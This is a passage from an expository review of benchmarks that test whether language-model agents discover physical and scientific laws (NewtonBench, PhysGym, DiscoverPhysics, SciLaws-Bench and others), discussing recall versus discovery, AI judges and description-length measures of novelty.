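GPT-4.1 could answer a third of the rearranged problems without data, but it solved only 5.8% of the altered-law tasks with data. When Zheng and colleagues asked it and two other models to guess the altered laws without experiments, none got any right, even when told that the law had been changed. Memory can still lead a model to a wrong answer. In one transcript, a model failed to fit the altered law of heat transfer and submitted the textbook Q = mcΔT, calling it the "universally recognized form". The paper prints all 108 altered laws, so later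 models may be able to recall them.

The last column shows the effect of letting the agents run their own code. All five models that scored below 40% without the tool improved, and all six above 40% got worse. GPT-5's drop of 2.6 points could be chance, since its scores varied by about that much between runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost ten points. Zheng and colleagues think strong models used the tool to refine an early guess instead of looking for a better one. About 69% of GPT-5-mini's code fitted functions to data, while GPT-4.1's mostly did arithmetic. The researchers also counted words such as "alternatively" and "perhaps" in the models' reasoning as signs of exploration, and the share of these words fell sharply for Gemini 2.5 Flash once it had the tool. This is weak evidence because the list also includes "but" and "however", and the researchers call it only suggestive.

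At the lowest noise level tested, 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell by 12 to 16%, which is more than one would expect from so little noise. If that level is a fraction of each reading, an agent could measure the exponent to within about 0.0002 by doubling the distance between two masses. The data would then easily identify the law, so the kind of limit that Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues calculated would not explain the drop. The scoring may be partly responsible, because the judge is told to treat an exponent of 2.02 as different from 2. A model that reports a fitted exponent without rounding it can therefore fail with an almost perfect formula. Prediction error stayed fairly stable as the noise increased, which fits this explanation.

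*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller models in November 2026, first with a basic agent and then with a program that makes the agent record its hypotheses and the evidence for each. The program raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 37.7% to 53.0% and Muse-Glimmer-30B's from 66.5% to 72.1%. No model exceeded 17.6% in the hardest setting. All three remained below GPT-5's 2025 scores, so these results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

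### PhysGym: true laws with the labels removed

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the real physical laws and varies how much the agent is told. Each of its 97 physics problems comes at four levels of prior knowledge, ranging from a full description of the situation to only anonymous variables such as var_1 and var_2. The agent can run up to 100 experiments and check one formula against the true one before giving its final answer.

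| What the agent sees | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | o4-mini (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 66.0 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Variable names and their meanings | 49.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Variable names only | 36.1 | 32.0 | 21.6 |
| Anonymous variables | 30.9 | 27.8 | 12.4 |

Removing the text roughly halved the success rate for all three models. When Gemini and o4-mini succeeded with anonymous variables, they used two to three times as many experiments as when they succeeded with the full description. On problems with ten or more variables, they succeeded only with the full description.

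The drop reflects more than recall, because the full description contains enough information to derive the answer from known principles. A good physicist would also do better with it than with unlabeled numbers. The bottom row is more useful to an auditor because Gemini solved those 30 problems with anonymous variables, when it had little information besides the data. It could still have recognized a familiar equation from its shape.

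### DiscoverPhysics: worlds with hidden structure

NewtonBench and PhysGym both tell the agent which quantities matter. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, wanted agents to work that out for themselves. They built 22 two-dimensional worlds of moving particles and kept half of them private. The public ones include:

- **A screened force:** the attraction is ordinary at short range but dies away exponentially at long range.
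- **Dark matter:** ten invisible particles pull on everything, in addition to 20 visible ones.
- **Three species:** 30 particles that look alike belong to three groups, one of which repels instead of attracting.
- **An oscillating force:** the force switches between attraction and repulsion at regular intervals.
- **An extra dimension:** the force follows one power of distance at short range and another at long range.

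In each round the agent places test particles, chooses when to measure them and receives their positions with 5% noise. It can also use a tool to fit the constants in a formula. After at most 16 rounds it submits a short explanation and a program that predicts how particles move.

An attempt passes only if the program's squared error on new particles is below 10% of the variance in their motion and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation against a guide written by people. Each model made five attempts at each world. The five models below did best, and four of the other six never passed.

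| Model | Explanation score | Normalized error | Passes per attempt (%) | Worlds passed within five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 9.1 |

The strongest model therefore passed half the worlds, but only when a single success in five attempts counted as a pass. A scientist studying a real system would not know which of five different answers had passed.

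Worlds with hidden structure were the hardest. In the world with three species of particles, every failed run of the two leading models gave all the particles the same strength. In the world with dark matter, no run's explanation included invisible matter. Instead, Claude Opus 4.7 exaggerated the pull of the visible particles, and GPT-5.5 added a spring-like force toward the center.

Other failures came from the choice of experiments. In one run with the oscillating force, Claude Opus 4.7 measured over longer times, saw the force reverse and found the law. In another, it measured only over very short times, when the force had barely changed, and confidently submitted a law with a constant force. Each formula fitted the data from its own run, but the data from the second run could not distinguish a constant force from an oscillating one.

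### Accurate predictions and correct explanations

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions and Claude Opus 4.7 had the best explanation score, which Wiemann and colleagues present as evidence that better prediction doesn't always mean better understanding. The averages alone are weak evidence for this, because the two models' explanation scores differ by 0.02 and each has a standard error of 0.03.

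The individual runs are better evidence. On the 11 public worlds, GPT-5.5's program met the error threshold in 35 of 55 runs. On all 22 worlds, only about 24 of its 110 runs passed on both error and explanation. Even if all 24 were on public worlds, at least 11 of those 35 accurate programs came with an explanation that did not pass. GPT-5.5's explanations also stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while its prediction error kept falling. Wiemann and colleagues think it settles on a formula early and then adjusts the constants.

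Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Their record-keeping program cut the model's prediction error on DiscoverPhysics to a tenth of what it had been, but the model's explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

A model can also find the right law and still make large prediction errors because of careless numerical work. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, GPT-5.5 identified the force in four of five runs but failed the prediction test. One of the test particles heads straight for the center, where the calculated force becomes infinite, and the submitted programs could not handle the close approach. One program sent the particle far outside the region where the other particles moved. Such problems accounted for eight of GPT-5.5's 20 prediction failures on the public worlds.

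NewtonBench's error measure can also hide failures because it skips missing values. Mandve and Fernando (2026), in *Explore, Then Commit*, checked 576 answers to NewtonBench tasks and found 14 that had a normal-looking error but gave no prediction for some test points. One answer covered only 770 of 4,259 points. Mandve and Fernando also tested a procedure that plans the agent's measurements. With GPT-4.1, it cut the average error by about three quarters, but the share of correct formulas rose only from 37.5% to 43.1%.

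As these cases show, residuals depend on both the formula and the program that computes them, so an auditor who relies on description length has reason to check the program before rejecting a formula for its long residuals.

### How new is an altered law?

Wiemann and colleagues object that NewtonBench changes the parameters of known laws but keeps the same family of functions, and that it tells the agent which variables matter. They make a related criticism of Gravity-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which an agent has a limited number of observations of two bodies moving under gravity. They argue that with only two bodies, it is obvious what to measure.

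The point about variables is fair, but the point about functions is only partly right. NewtonBench also turns products into sums and sines into cosines, but 47 of its 108 altered laws are plain products of powers, like Newton's law of gravity. In the simplest setting, an agent can find such a law without knowing any physics by doubling one input at a time and seeing how the output changes. If doubling the distance divides the force by 2.83, which is 2^1.5, the exponent is −1.5. The method fails for (m₁ + m₂)², because the effect of doubling one mass then depends on the other.

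Mandve and Fernando's procedure includes a check of this kind and gives the agent the estimated exponents. They used one medium-level law from each of the 12 areas, and there were seven that GPT-4.1-mini did not recover in any configuration. In Zheng and colleagues' first series of alterations, exactly seven of the medium-level laws are not products of powers. If Mandve and Fernando used that series, the model may have recovered only the laws that are products of powers, for which the check supplies the exponents.

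Zheng and colleagues argue that their design avoids a three-way trade-off. Little-known real laws are scarce, models may recall rearranged laws, and invented equations have no connection to real phenomena. Altered laws keep that connection, and researchers can produce as many as they like. Someone who knows the original law can also state the change briefly.

Some altered laws have only a weak connection to real phenomena. Zheng and colleagues sorted their 108 laws by plausibility and put 70 in the top group. Another 14 break a basic principle, for example by making the force between two bodies depend on only one of their masses. The other 24 give impossible results under ordinary conditions. In some of these, the heat transferred grows without limit as the temperature difference shrinks to zero.

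DiscoverPhysics avoids the familiar forms, but people have to design each world and write its scoring guide. It therefore has only 22 worlds, and solving one more or one fewer changes a model's score by 4.5 points. Recall can also still help, because screened forces, dark matter and extra dimensions are standard ideas in physics, and a model trained on text about them can test for them. It cannot recall which idea applies to which world, so it still has to work that out from experiments.

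In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared original and altered laws using the same task and inputs. Nine models received four observations each and had to write the law. On classical laws, they succeeded 58.6% of the time with the original version and never with the altered one. On relations from papers published between April and September 2026, the average success rates were 21.3% with the original version and 8.9% with the altered one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar knowledge hinders the models when the law has changed.

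A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the data were probably insufficient in many cases, whether or not prior knowledge interfered. Four readings are just enough to determine a constant and three exponents, and too few for most other forms. A model that can recall the law has to fit little more than its constants, but with an altered law it also has to find the form.

More data did not help much, though. When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments without a preset limit, it solved only 1.7% of the altered classical laws (one run in 60). GPT-5, a much older model, solved three quarters of NewtonBench. SciGame requires every prediction to fall within a tolerance and the expression to match exactly, and it ends a run once the agent is confident enough. Such differences probably explain more of the gap than ability does, so scores from the two benchmarks can't be compared.

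### Can an AI judge grade an explanation?

Judging an explanation leaves more room for error than judging whether two equations are equivalent, which is a narrow task that people can check. DiscoverPhysics uses a single judge from the same family as the model with the best explanation score. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that the judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations above Claude Opus 4.7's when the agents had two, four or eight rounds. These results show that any bias was too weak to decide every comparison, but they do not rule out a small one, which would be enough to produce a lead of 0.02.

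In one published example, a model predicted new data accurately with the wrong law. The force in that world comes from a field equation whose usual operator is raised to a fractional power. Qwen3.5-397B submitted an inverse-square law, which had a mean squared error of only 0.0005 on new particles. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it left out the fractional operator and the force's slower decline with distance.

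The model's law may be correct, although it looks like a wrong law that happens to predict well. In two dimensions, if the fractional power is one half, the modified equation produces exactly an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.16, which is the value the model reported. If the world uses that power, the model found the correct force and lost marks for not naming the equation behind it. No experiment of the kind available to the model could have distinguished the two descriptions.

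Which model ranks first can also depend on the judge's standards. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a simulated room called LongChang, where balls and boxes obey altered physics. A discovery counted only if the reported law was correct and the recorded experiments supported every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models made none.

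The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored almost the same on correctness alone, at 19.0% and 16.7%. The gap between them came from the judgment of evidence, which GPT-6 Astra's reports passed 97.6% of the time and Claude Opus 5's never passed. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two models with the highest pass rates on evidence were also from OpenAI. The judge may favor models from its own developer, or those models may write more careful reports. A second judge from another company, or a sample graded by people, would help show which explanation is right.

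### From invented worlds to real science

Zheng and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to chemistry and biology, because scientists in every field isolate variables and look for mathematical relationships. Results from Yu and colleagues, who tested the same three models on NewtonBench and on simulated enzyme reactions, give some reason for doubt. With the basic agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest score of the three in chemistry (87.7%) and the lowest on NewtonBench (37.7%). Muse-Glimmer-30B had the highest score on NewtonBench (66.5%) and scored 69.1% in chemistry. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but their ranking changed even between two simulations.

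These tests are also more structured than real research. In most of them, somebody has already chosen the problem, built the apparatus and made sure that a short law exists. In LongChang, the agent is told only to explore, so it has to choose the problem itself. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might have changed and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

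The models also reported laws that did not exist. One of the LongChang scenes has ordinary physics, and the judge rejected 36% of the reports on it for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation. One model concluded that a gray floor tile was slippery because a ball rolled farther on it, but the ball had already been moving when the model pushed it. A benchmark in which every world contains a hidden law cannot detect this kind of mistake.

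Expecting a new law to resemble known laws is a handicap in an altered world, so invented worlds are in this respect harder than real ones. In the real world, a scientist with that expectation will often be right, and the learned priors described earlier rely on it too. A system that does badly in invented worlds may still be useful in a real laboratory, where most of what it remembers is true.

A high score therefore shows that a system can work out a law it has not read, under the conditions of the test. When the same system produces a formula for real data, it may still have recalled that formula from its training. An auditor can get better evidence by altering the law in that problem, keeping realistic ranges and noise, and checking whether the system's formula changes with the data.

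## Recall, fit and scientific validity measured on real research data

Developers know the right answer in an altered world, but nobody knows it for real measurements, so the best comparison is the formula that specialists already use. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* makes that comparison with SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems from 381 scientific papers with about eight million measurements. Its September 2026 results cover 14 language models. The problems come from active research in six fields, unlike the altered textbook laws that Zheng and colleagues used, and the benchmark's developers preferred topics where the published formulas leave room for improvement.

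### Two tests for each problem

In the first test, the model receives a fixed table of real measurements and has up to 30 turns to analyze them with code and submit a formula. The developers hold back other data for testing, often from later years or a wider range of conditions. In 52 of the problems, the same form of equation must fit several groups, each with its own constants, like GraphED's materials. In the problem on the refractive index of crystals, the model receives data on 11 materials. The evaluator then fits the formula's constants to short-wavelength data from three new materials and tests the formula at long wavelengths.

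The fit score compares the formula's error on the test data, E, with the error of the best published formula, E_ref:

fit = 1 − E/(2E_ref),

with negative values set to zero. A score of 0.5 ties with the published formula, and 1 is a perfect prediction. When E is the typical size of an error, the score converts easily into description length. A score of 0.75 means half the published formula's error, which saves about one bit per measurement if the errors follow a bell curve.

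The second score, validity, measures whether the formula behaves as a law in that field should. The developers used the source papers to write a checklist for each problem. An item might require that the output never be negative, that it rise with a certain input, or that the formula contain a physically meaningful term. Validity is the share of items the formula satisfies, but it drops to zero if the formula fails the check for gaming described in a later section.

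The other test replaces the real data with a simulator that follows a hidden law. AI agents proposed the laws, which are variants of published formulas, and the developers screened them for plausibility. One variant adds a term to a formula for earthquake shaking to account for the energy that rock absorbs over distance. The developers fitted each variant's constants to the real data and took the simulator's noise from the real residuals. The model being tested starts without data and can run up to ten rounds of experiments.

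This test gives each formula a structure score of 0.25 for the right variables or trend, 0.5 for the published form, 0.75 for the published form with most of the added terms, and 1 for the full hidden law.

### What models write without the data

To find out which formulas the models already knew, the developers gave them each variable's name, unit, description and typical range, but no data, and asked for the standard formula. Each model made five attempts per problem. The developers counted the best published formula as recalled if at least three attempts matched its form.

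The models recalled the formula in 31.7% of the 1,652 combinations of model and problem. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, at 15.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 the highest, at 44.1%. All 14 models recalled 11 of the formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law, the Gutenberg–Richter law on how often earthquakes of different sizes occur, and a formula for how gravity varies with latitude. No model recalled any of 46 others. The developers ran the same audit on the Feynman equations with ten OpenAI models, which recalled 58.8% of those equations but only 28.3% of the SciLaws-Bench formulas.

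The audit can miss recall. If a model has a 20% chance of writing the right form on each attempt, the audit would fail to detect its recall 94% of the time. Yet if the same model tried ten forms from memory while working on the problem, it would have about an 89% chance of including the right one. The audit can also miss recall because its prompt asks for the most commonly cited formula, while the target is the one that fits best. To check how much this mattered, the developers also accepted any published formula that explained at least 90% of the variance, and the recall rate rose by only about half a percentage point.

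A good guess can also look like recall in the audit. An animal's metabolic rate is related to its mass by a simple power law, a form that a scientist might well try first without having read about the relationship. An auditor can treat guessing and recall alike, because in both cases the model did not need the data to find the form.

Another test for recall is to remove the variable names, as PhysGym did. In *LLM-ACES*, Qwen3-32B exactly recovered 17 of the 63 systems in ODEBench, a collection of differential equations, but only two when the variables were anonymous. The observations kept the same numerical structure, so most of the 17 successes probably depended on the names.

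SciLaws-Bench always gives the model the variables' names. Like NewtonBench and PhysGym, it also tells the model which variables to consider. Its developers acknowledge that this setup covers only part of discovery.

### Published forms and hidden terms

Recall went with success on the published part of a hidden law, but not with success on the whole of it.

| Result, averaged over models | Most widely recalled problems (%) | Problems no model recalled (%) |
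|---|---|---|
| Simulator: found at least the published form | 92 | 61 |
| Simulator: found the full hidden law | 12–13 | 12–13 |
| Real data: about level with the best published formula | 49 | 16 |
| Real data: beat the best published formula | 12 | 36 |

The 61% in the first row is encouraging because no model had passed the recall audit on those problems, so in most cases the models found the published form with the help of their experiments. The drop from 92% may not be due entirely to recall, since famous formulas are often short, which also makes them easier to find from data.

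Of the attempts that reached the published form, about 14% went on to find the full law on the most widely recalled problems, compared with about 20% on problems no model recalled. This may be because models stop searching for more terms once they reach a familiar formula. The difference is uncertain, because so few problems are widely recalled that a single unusual one could change the result.

GPT-6 found the full hidden law in 42% of all problems and in 39% of those that no model recalled. The other 13 models averaged about 10%, and GPT-4o-mini never succeeded. The hidden laws were new, so GPT-6 could not have recalled them whole, but it could have known the added terms from related formulas. Seismologists, for example, often include a term for the energy that rock absorbs.

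Some failures may be due to the data. The developers reduced the noise where necessary so that the hidden law would account for about 90% of the variance, but they set no similar threshold for the added term alone. Suppose the term takes 10 nats to state and noise makes up 10% of the variance. The earlier estimate, N ≈ 2Δs²/d², then gives about 200 measurements before a term that accounts for 1% of the variance shortens the description, and about 2,000 for a term that accounts for 0.1%. On the smallest problems a model can take only 300 measurements, including repeats.

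The structure scores also depend on an AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which assigned the validity scores too, while GPT-4.1 judged recall. Five experts independently rescored a sample of 135 answers for each of the three measures, without seeing the AI judges' decisions.

| Decision | Judge agreed with the expert majority (%) | Agreement corrected for chance | Range between pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
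| Recalled or not | 89 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Checklist item satisfied or not | 92 | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Structure score | 66.7 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |

(A corrected value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would give. For structure, the correction counts near misses as partial agreement.)

The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. On structure, 98.5% of the judge's scores were within one level of the majority's. But one level separates the full law from a near miss, so the rates of full recovery are less certain than the corrected agreement suggests. The sample also came from nine models that the developers tested before GPT-6.

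On real data, a model that recalls the best published formula can submit it and tie. GPT-5.5 did this with the formula for gravity and got a fit score of 0.50. No model recalled the formula for the efficiency of chillers, the machines that cool large buildings. GPT-5.5 fitted a new one that scored 0.81, with 38% of the published formula's error. The published formulas for little-known problems may also be weaker and so easier to beat. A formula counts as beating the published one if it scores above 0.52, which means its error is at least 4% smaller. A 4% reduction saves about 0.06 bits per measurement, or about 60 bits over 1,000 measurements. This is evidence that the formula predicts better, but not that it describes the right mechanism.

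### Better fit without better science

An earlier round of tests with nine models gives average scores on all three measures:

| Model | Recalled (%) | Fit | Validity | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.8 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 35.6 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.9 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 31.4 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
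| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.6 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 31.4 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.7 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

GPT-6 later scored 0.14 higher than GPT-5.5 on structure, but only about 0.01 higher on fit and validity, differences small enough that they could be chance. In the earlier round, the models that most often beat the published formulas also most often found the full hidden laws (correlation 0.97), but across GPT-5.5's individual problems the correlation was only 0.04. A model's average fit is therefore a good guide to its general ability, but its fit on a single problem barely predicts whether it can find that problem's hidden law.

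Fit was also a poor guide to validity. For each problem, the developers compared every pair of models whose formulas differed in fit. The formula with the better fit had the higher validity in only 53.6% of 9,279 comparisons, after an adjustment for ties in validity. The usual adjustment counts a tie as half an agreement, which pulls the result toward 50%. Ties are probably common, because the checklists are short (about seven items in the expert sample) and most formulas satisfy most items. In the nine-model round, agreement was 54.9% overall but 69.5% for pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4.

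A problem about the proton shows how a formula can satisfy the whole checklist and still predict badly. The models had 37 measurements of a quantity that reflects how electric charge is spread inside the proton, and the test data came from stronger collisions than any of these. GPT-5.4-mini tried several formulas, all with a typical error of about 0.012 on the training data, but at the far end of the test range their predictions ran from 0.09 to 1.02. The one it submitted scored 0.44 for fit, third-best of the 14 models. Eight models scored zero for fit, and seven of those had perfect validity. Description length would not have helped much in choosing between GPT-5.4-mini's formulas, because the residuals took about the same number of bits to encode for each one and only the forms and constants differed.

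The opposite happened with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which scientists have measured at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. On the real data, GPT-5.5 submitted a cubic trend plus three yearly cycles. It scored 0.78 and beat a published formula with 12 constants, but a cubic with added cycles can follow almost any slow trend with a seasonal pattern. In the simulator, where the hidden trend was exponential, the same model fitted an exponential and then submitted a quadratic instead:

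369.40 + 1.880x + 0.01375x²,

where x is the number of years since 2000 and the result is in parts per million. The structure score was 0.25. The quadratic follows the data closely from 1958 to 2026, but for 1860 it gives 376 parts per million. Air trapped in ice shows that the real figure was about 286.

GPT-5.5 also had the reverse result on the refractive index of crystals. In the simulator it found the full hidden law, but on the real data it submitted a different kind of formula, with an error almost 60% larger than that of the best published formula.

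The developers' main example of a good fit with poor validity comes from nuclear physics. The data show how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons of different energies. Capture rises sharply at certain energies, called resonances. Qwen3.7-Max's formula had the best fit of any model's, at 0.73, but it included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that was not in the data. It satisfied only two of the five checklist items and failed the check for gaming, so its validity was zero.

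Real gold has a resonance at almost exactly this energy, although the developers call it nonexistent. Massimi, Domingo-Pardo and colleagues measured it at 46.63 electronvolts at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory (*197Au(n,γ) cross section in the resonance region*, 2010). It is about a hundredth as strong as gold's main resonance at 4.9 electronvolts. Qwen3.7-Max may have memorized it from published tables, or its fit may have put a peak there by accident. Either way, the model should get no credit for discovering the resonance from this data set. But the developers should have said that the data do not show the resonance, not that it does not exist.

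A checklist based on existing papers can also penalize a correct formula for differing from earlier ones. In Wien's radiation formula, the intensity at each frequency approaches a limit as the temperature rises. A checklist written in 1899 might have made that a requirement, and Planck's formula, in which the intensity keeps growing, would have failed it. The developers acknowledge a different weakness, that the literature may omit relevant requirements. When a formula fits well but fails a checklist item, an auditor should find out whether the item is based on a well-tested principle or only on the formulas scientists have used so far.

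### Better laws than the ones submitted

Models often found a better formula than the one they submitted. On the 66 problems with a single group, the developers reran the code from each attempt and scored the candidate formulas on the test data. On average, GPT-5.4-mini's best candidate scored 0.14 higher for fit than its submission. The gap was 0.03 to 0.04 for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Some gap is inevitable, because the developers chose the best candidate after seeing the test results, while the models had only the training data.

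In a further experiment, GPT-5.4-mini made 20 attempts at each of the 118 problems and then chose among its own formulas. It picked one from each group of five, then one from those four. Going from five attempts to 20 raised the best fit among all its formulas by 0.045 and the best validity by 0.053, but the formulas it chose improved by less than 0.02 on either measure.

In the groups of five, 60% of the winners had a rival that was at least as good on both fit and validity and better on one of them, so trading fit for validity does not fully explain the model's choices. A random choice might not have done much worse, since among five equally valid formulas that differ in fit, it would have a better rival 80% of the time.

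These results come from a small model, and the narrower gaps for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that stronger models choose better. The developers did not test whether using description length would improve the choice. A model could calculate it from the training data, but where several formulas fit those data equally well, as with the proton, description length would favor the shortest, which might still fail outside the training range. An auditor should ask to see the rejected candidates as well as the submitted formula, because the places where their predictions differ show which new measurements would best test it.

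## Description length relative to what is already known

The recall audit in SciLaws-Bench checks only whether a model writes the published formula without data. A yes or no doesn't describe a law of gravity with an exponent of 1.5 well, because nobody could recall it, but anyone who knows Newton's law already knows most of it. One can measure how much of a formula is new by supposing that Bob knows existing science and counting only the bits that Alice has to add.

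### Conditional description length and gain

The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. It obeys a chain rule, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives as

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x*),

up to a constant that does not depend on x or y. Here x* is the shortest program that prints x. Describing x and y together therefore takes as many bits as describing x and then describing y to someone who has x*. If that person has only x, the rule still holds to within a logarithmic term.

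A similar rule applies when Bob has some background knowledge B from the start. For a hypothesis H and data D it becomes, again to within a logarithmic term,

K(H, D|B) = K(H|B) + K(D|H, B).

This is the two-part code with B supplied for free. No program can compute K in general, so an auditor has to replace it with lengths L from a practical code. The conditional description length L(H|B) is then the number of bits needed to state H to someone who knows B. The gain is

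L(D|B) − [L(H|B) + L(D|H, B)],

where L(D|B) is the length of the data under the best account that people who know B already have. It is the number of bits that H saves over that account, after subtracting the bits that state H.

Alice's 100 readings took 1,000 bits as a raw table and 340 with her formula. Suppose B contains 1,000 known formulas, and the one scientists use for such readings narrows each reading to 32 neighboring numbers. Naming that formula takes 10 bits and its residuals take 500, so L(D|B) is 510 bits.

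| What Alice sends | Formula given B (bits) | Data given formula and B (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual formula, recalled | 10 | 500 | 0 |
| A known formula from another field | 10 | 300 | 200 |
| The usual formula with one change | 17 | 300 | 193 |
| A new law | 40 | 300 | 170 |
| An arbitrary formula that fits no better | 60 | 500 | −50 |
| A polynomial through every point | 1,000 | 0 | −490 |

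Relative to what is already known, a recalled law takes few bits to state but does not shorten the description of the data any further. A new law takes many bits to state but shortens that description by more, which an arbitrary formula never does. Comparing a new law with the raw table overstates what it adds. Alice's new law saves 660 bits against the raw table, but the usual formula had already saved 490 of them, so her law adds a saving of 170 bits.

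If Alice fixed her codes before seeing the readings, the gain also tests the usual formula. The 10 bits that name the usual formula don't count in this test, so Alice's message with the new law is 160 bits shorter than the residuals alone. If the usual formula and its description of the noise were correct, the probability of a saving this large would be at most 1 in 2^160, by the no-hypercompression inequality.

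### How far an altered law is from Newton's

The altered law Gm₁m₂/r^1.5 has nine nodes: two multiplications, a division, a power, and the five leaves G, m₁, m₂, r and 1.5. Multiplication occurs twice, so there are eight distinct symbols, and the form takes 9 log₂ 8 = 27 bits. If the exponent can be any of the eight multiples of 0.5 from 0.5 to 4, its value takes another 3 bits, for a total of 30 bits.

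Newton's law has the same tree with a 2 in place of the 1.5. If Bob knows Newton's law, Alice can name the changed node in log₂ 9 = 3.2 bits and pick one of the seven other exponents in 2.8 bits, for a total of 6 bits.

A complete code needs slightly more bits. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi describe a string to a receiver who has another of the same length by stating the length, the number of places where the two differ, and those places. Bob already knows the length, but Alice still has to tell him how many nodes changed, which takes about 3 bits. If he doesn't know which of NewtonBench's 12 laws she means, naming it takes another 3.6. With both, the total is about 13 bits, less than half the number needed to describe the law from scratch.

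NewtonBench makes its harder versions by adding more changes of the same kind. Some of these add an operator instead of replacing a symbol, so a rough code needs about 7 bits per change.

| Version | Form from scratch (bits) | Changes to Newton's law | Given Newton's law (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: Gm₁m₂/r^1.5 | 27 | 1 | about 7 |
| Medium: G(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 | 35 | 2 | about 14 |
| Hard: G(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 | 37 | 3 | about 22 |

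Seven bits can distinguish only 128 possibilities, and a computer could fit them all in moments. Three changes give about four million possibilities, slightly fewer than the 5.2 million trees in the exhaustive search on cosmological data. By comparison, there are 134 million ways to write nine symbols from a set of eight, although few are valid formulas.

The laws in altered-law tasks can therefore differ only slightly from known physics. Success on these tasks shows that a system will correct a remembered law when the data contradict it, but it is weaker evidence that the system could find a law unlike any in a textbook.

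A change to a known law can be valuable even if it takes few bits to describe. If the readings cover distances from 1 to 10 with errors of about 1%, the altered law saves about 5 bits per reading over a refitted inverse-square law, so a handful of readings save as many bits as the change adds. Planck's "−1" also took few bits to describe, and a single measurement could have saved that many.

### Whose knowledge counts

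Grünwald observes that knowledge of a subject can guide the choice of code. Conditional description length makes that knowledge explicit, but someone has to decide what it includes, and that decision depends on the claim being made.

If the claim is that an AI system discovered something new to science, B should be the scientific literature up to the date of the result, and L(D|B) should use the best published formula. If B were a textbook, a formula that specialists have used for decades would look new.

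If the claim is about what the system can do, B should be what the model learned in training. If a model that had never read Balmer's formula worked it out from four wavelengths, physicists would learn nothing new, but the model would have done what Balmer did. Conversely, a formula may look new to every reviewer when the model only recalled it from an obscure thesis in its training data.

A larger B does not automatically make formulas shorter to describe. With codewords of equal length, naming one of 100 textbook equations takes 6.6 bits, while naming one of ten million formulas in the literature takes 23, almost as many as writing out the form of Newton's law. To save more, the code has to give well-known formulas shorter codewords, or the description of the problem has to reduce the number of candidates. A problem involving two masses and a distance, for example, leaves few.

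B must also exclude the data. If it contained Tycho Brahe's observations, L(D|B) would be close to zero, and Kepler's laws could gain nothing.

### A language model's probability as an estimate

Nobody can search a model's training data by hand, but the model's own probabilities reflect what it was trained on. An auditor can give the model a description of the problem, without the data the formula must fit, and add up −log₂ p over the tokens of the formula. The total estimates L(H|B), where B is the training data plus the description. The probabilities are biased toward famous equations, which is a drawback when they serve as a prior but is necessary for measuring recall.

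Another way to estimate L(H|B) is to sample answers and count how often the formula appears. The recall audit did this with five attempts. Three successes in five suggest a probability of about 0.6, or 0.7 bits. No successes in five suggest only that the probability is probably below 0.45, so L(H|B) is more than about 1 bit. Five attempts are therefore too few to distinguish a formula at 2 bits from one at 200 bits. Measuring 20 bits by sampling would take about a million attempts for each success.

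Adding up token probabilities avoids this limit but has several faults:

- **Equivalent forms.** A model can write r^1.5 as r√r, and many formulas have dozens of equivalent versions. Their probabilities should be added together. If ten versions each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the law takes 10 bits, not the 13.3 that any one version suggests. The figure for a single version is only an upper limit.
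- **Tuning.** Developers train most models further to give the answers people want, which concentrates the probability on a few responses. A tuned model may have read about six force laws and still give nearly all its probability to the inverse-square law.
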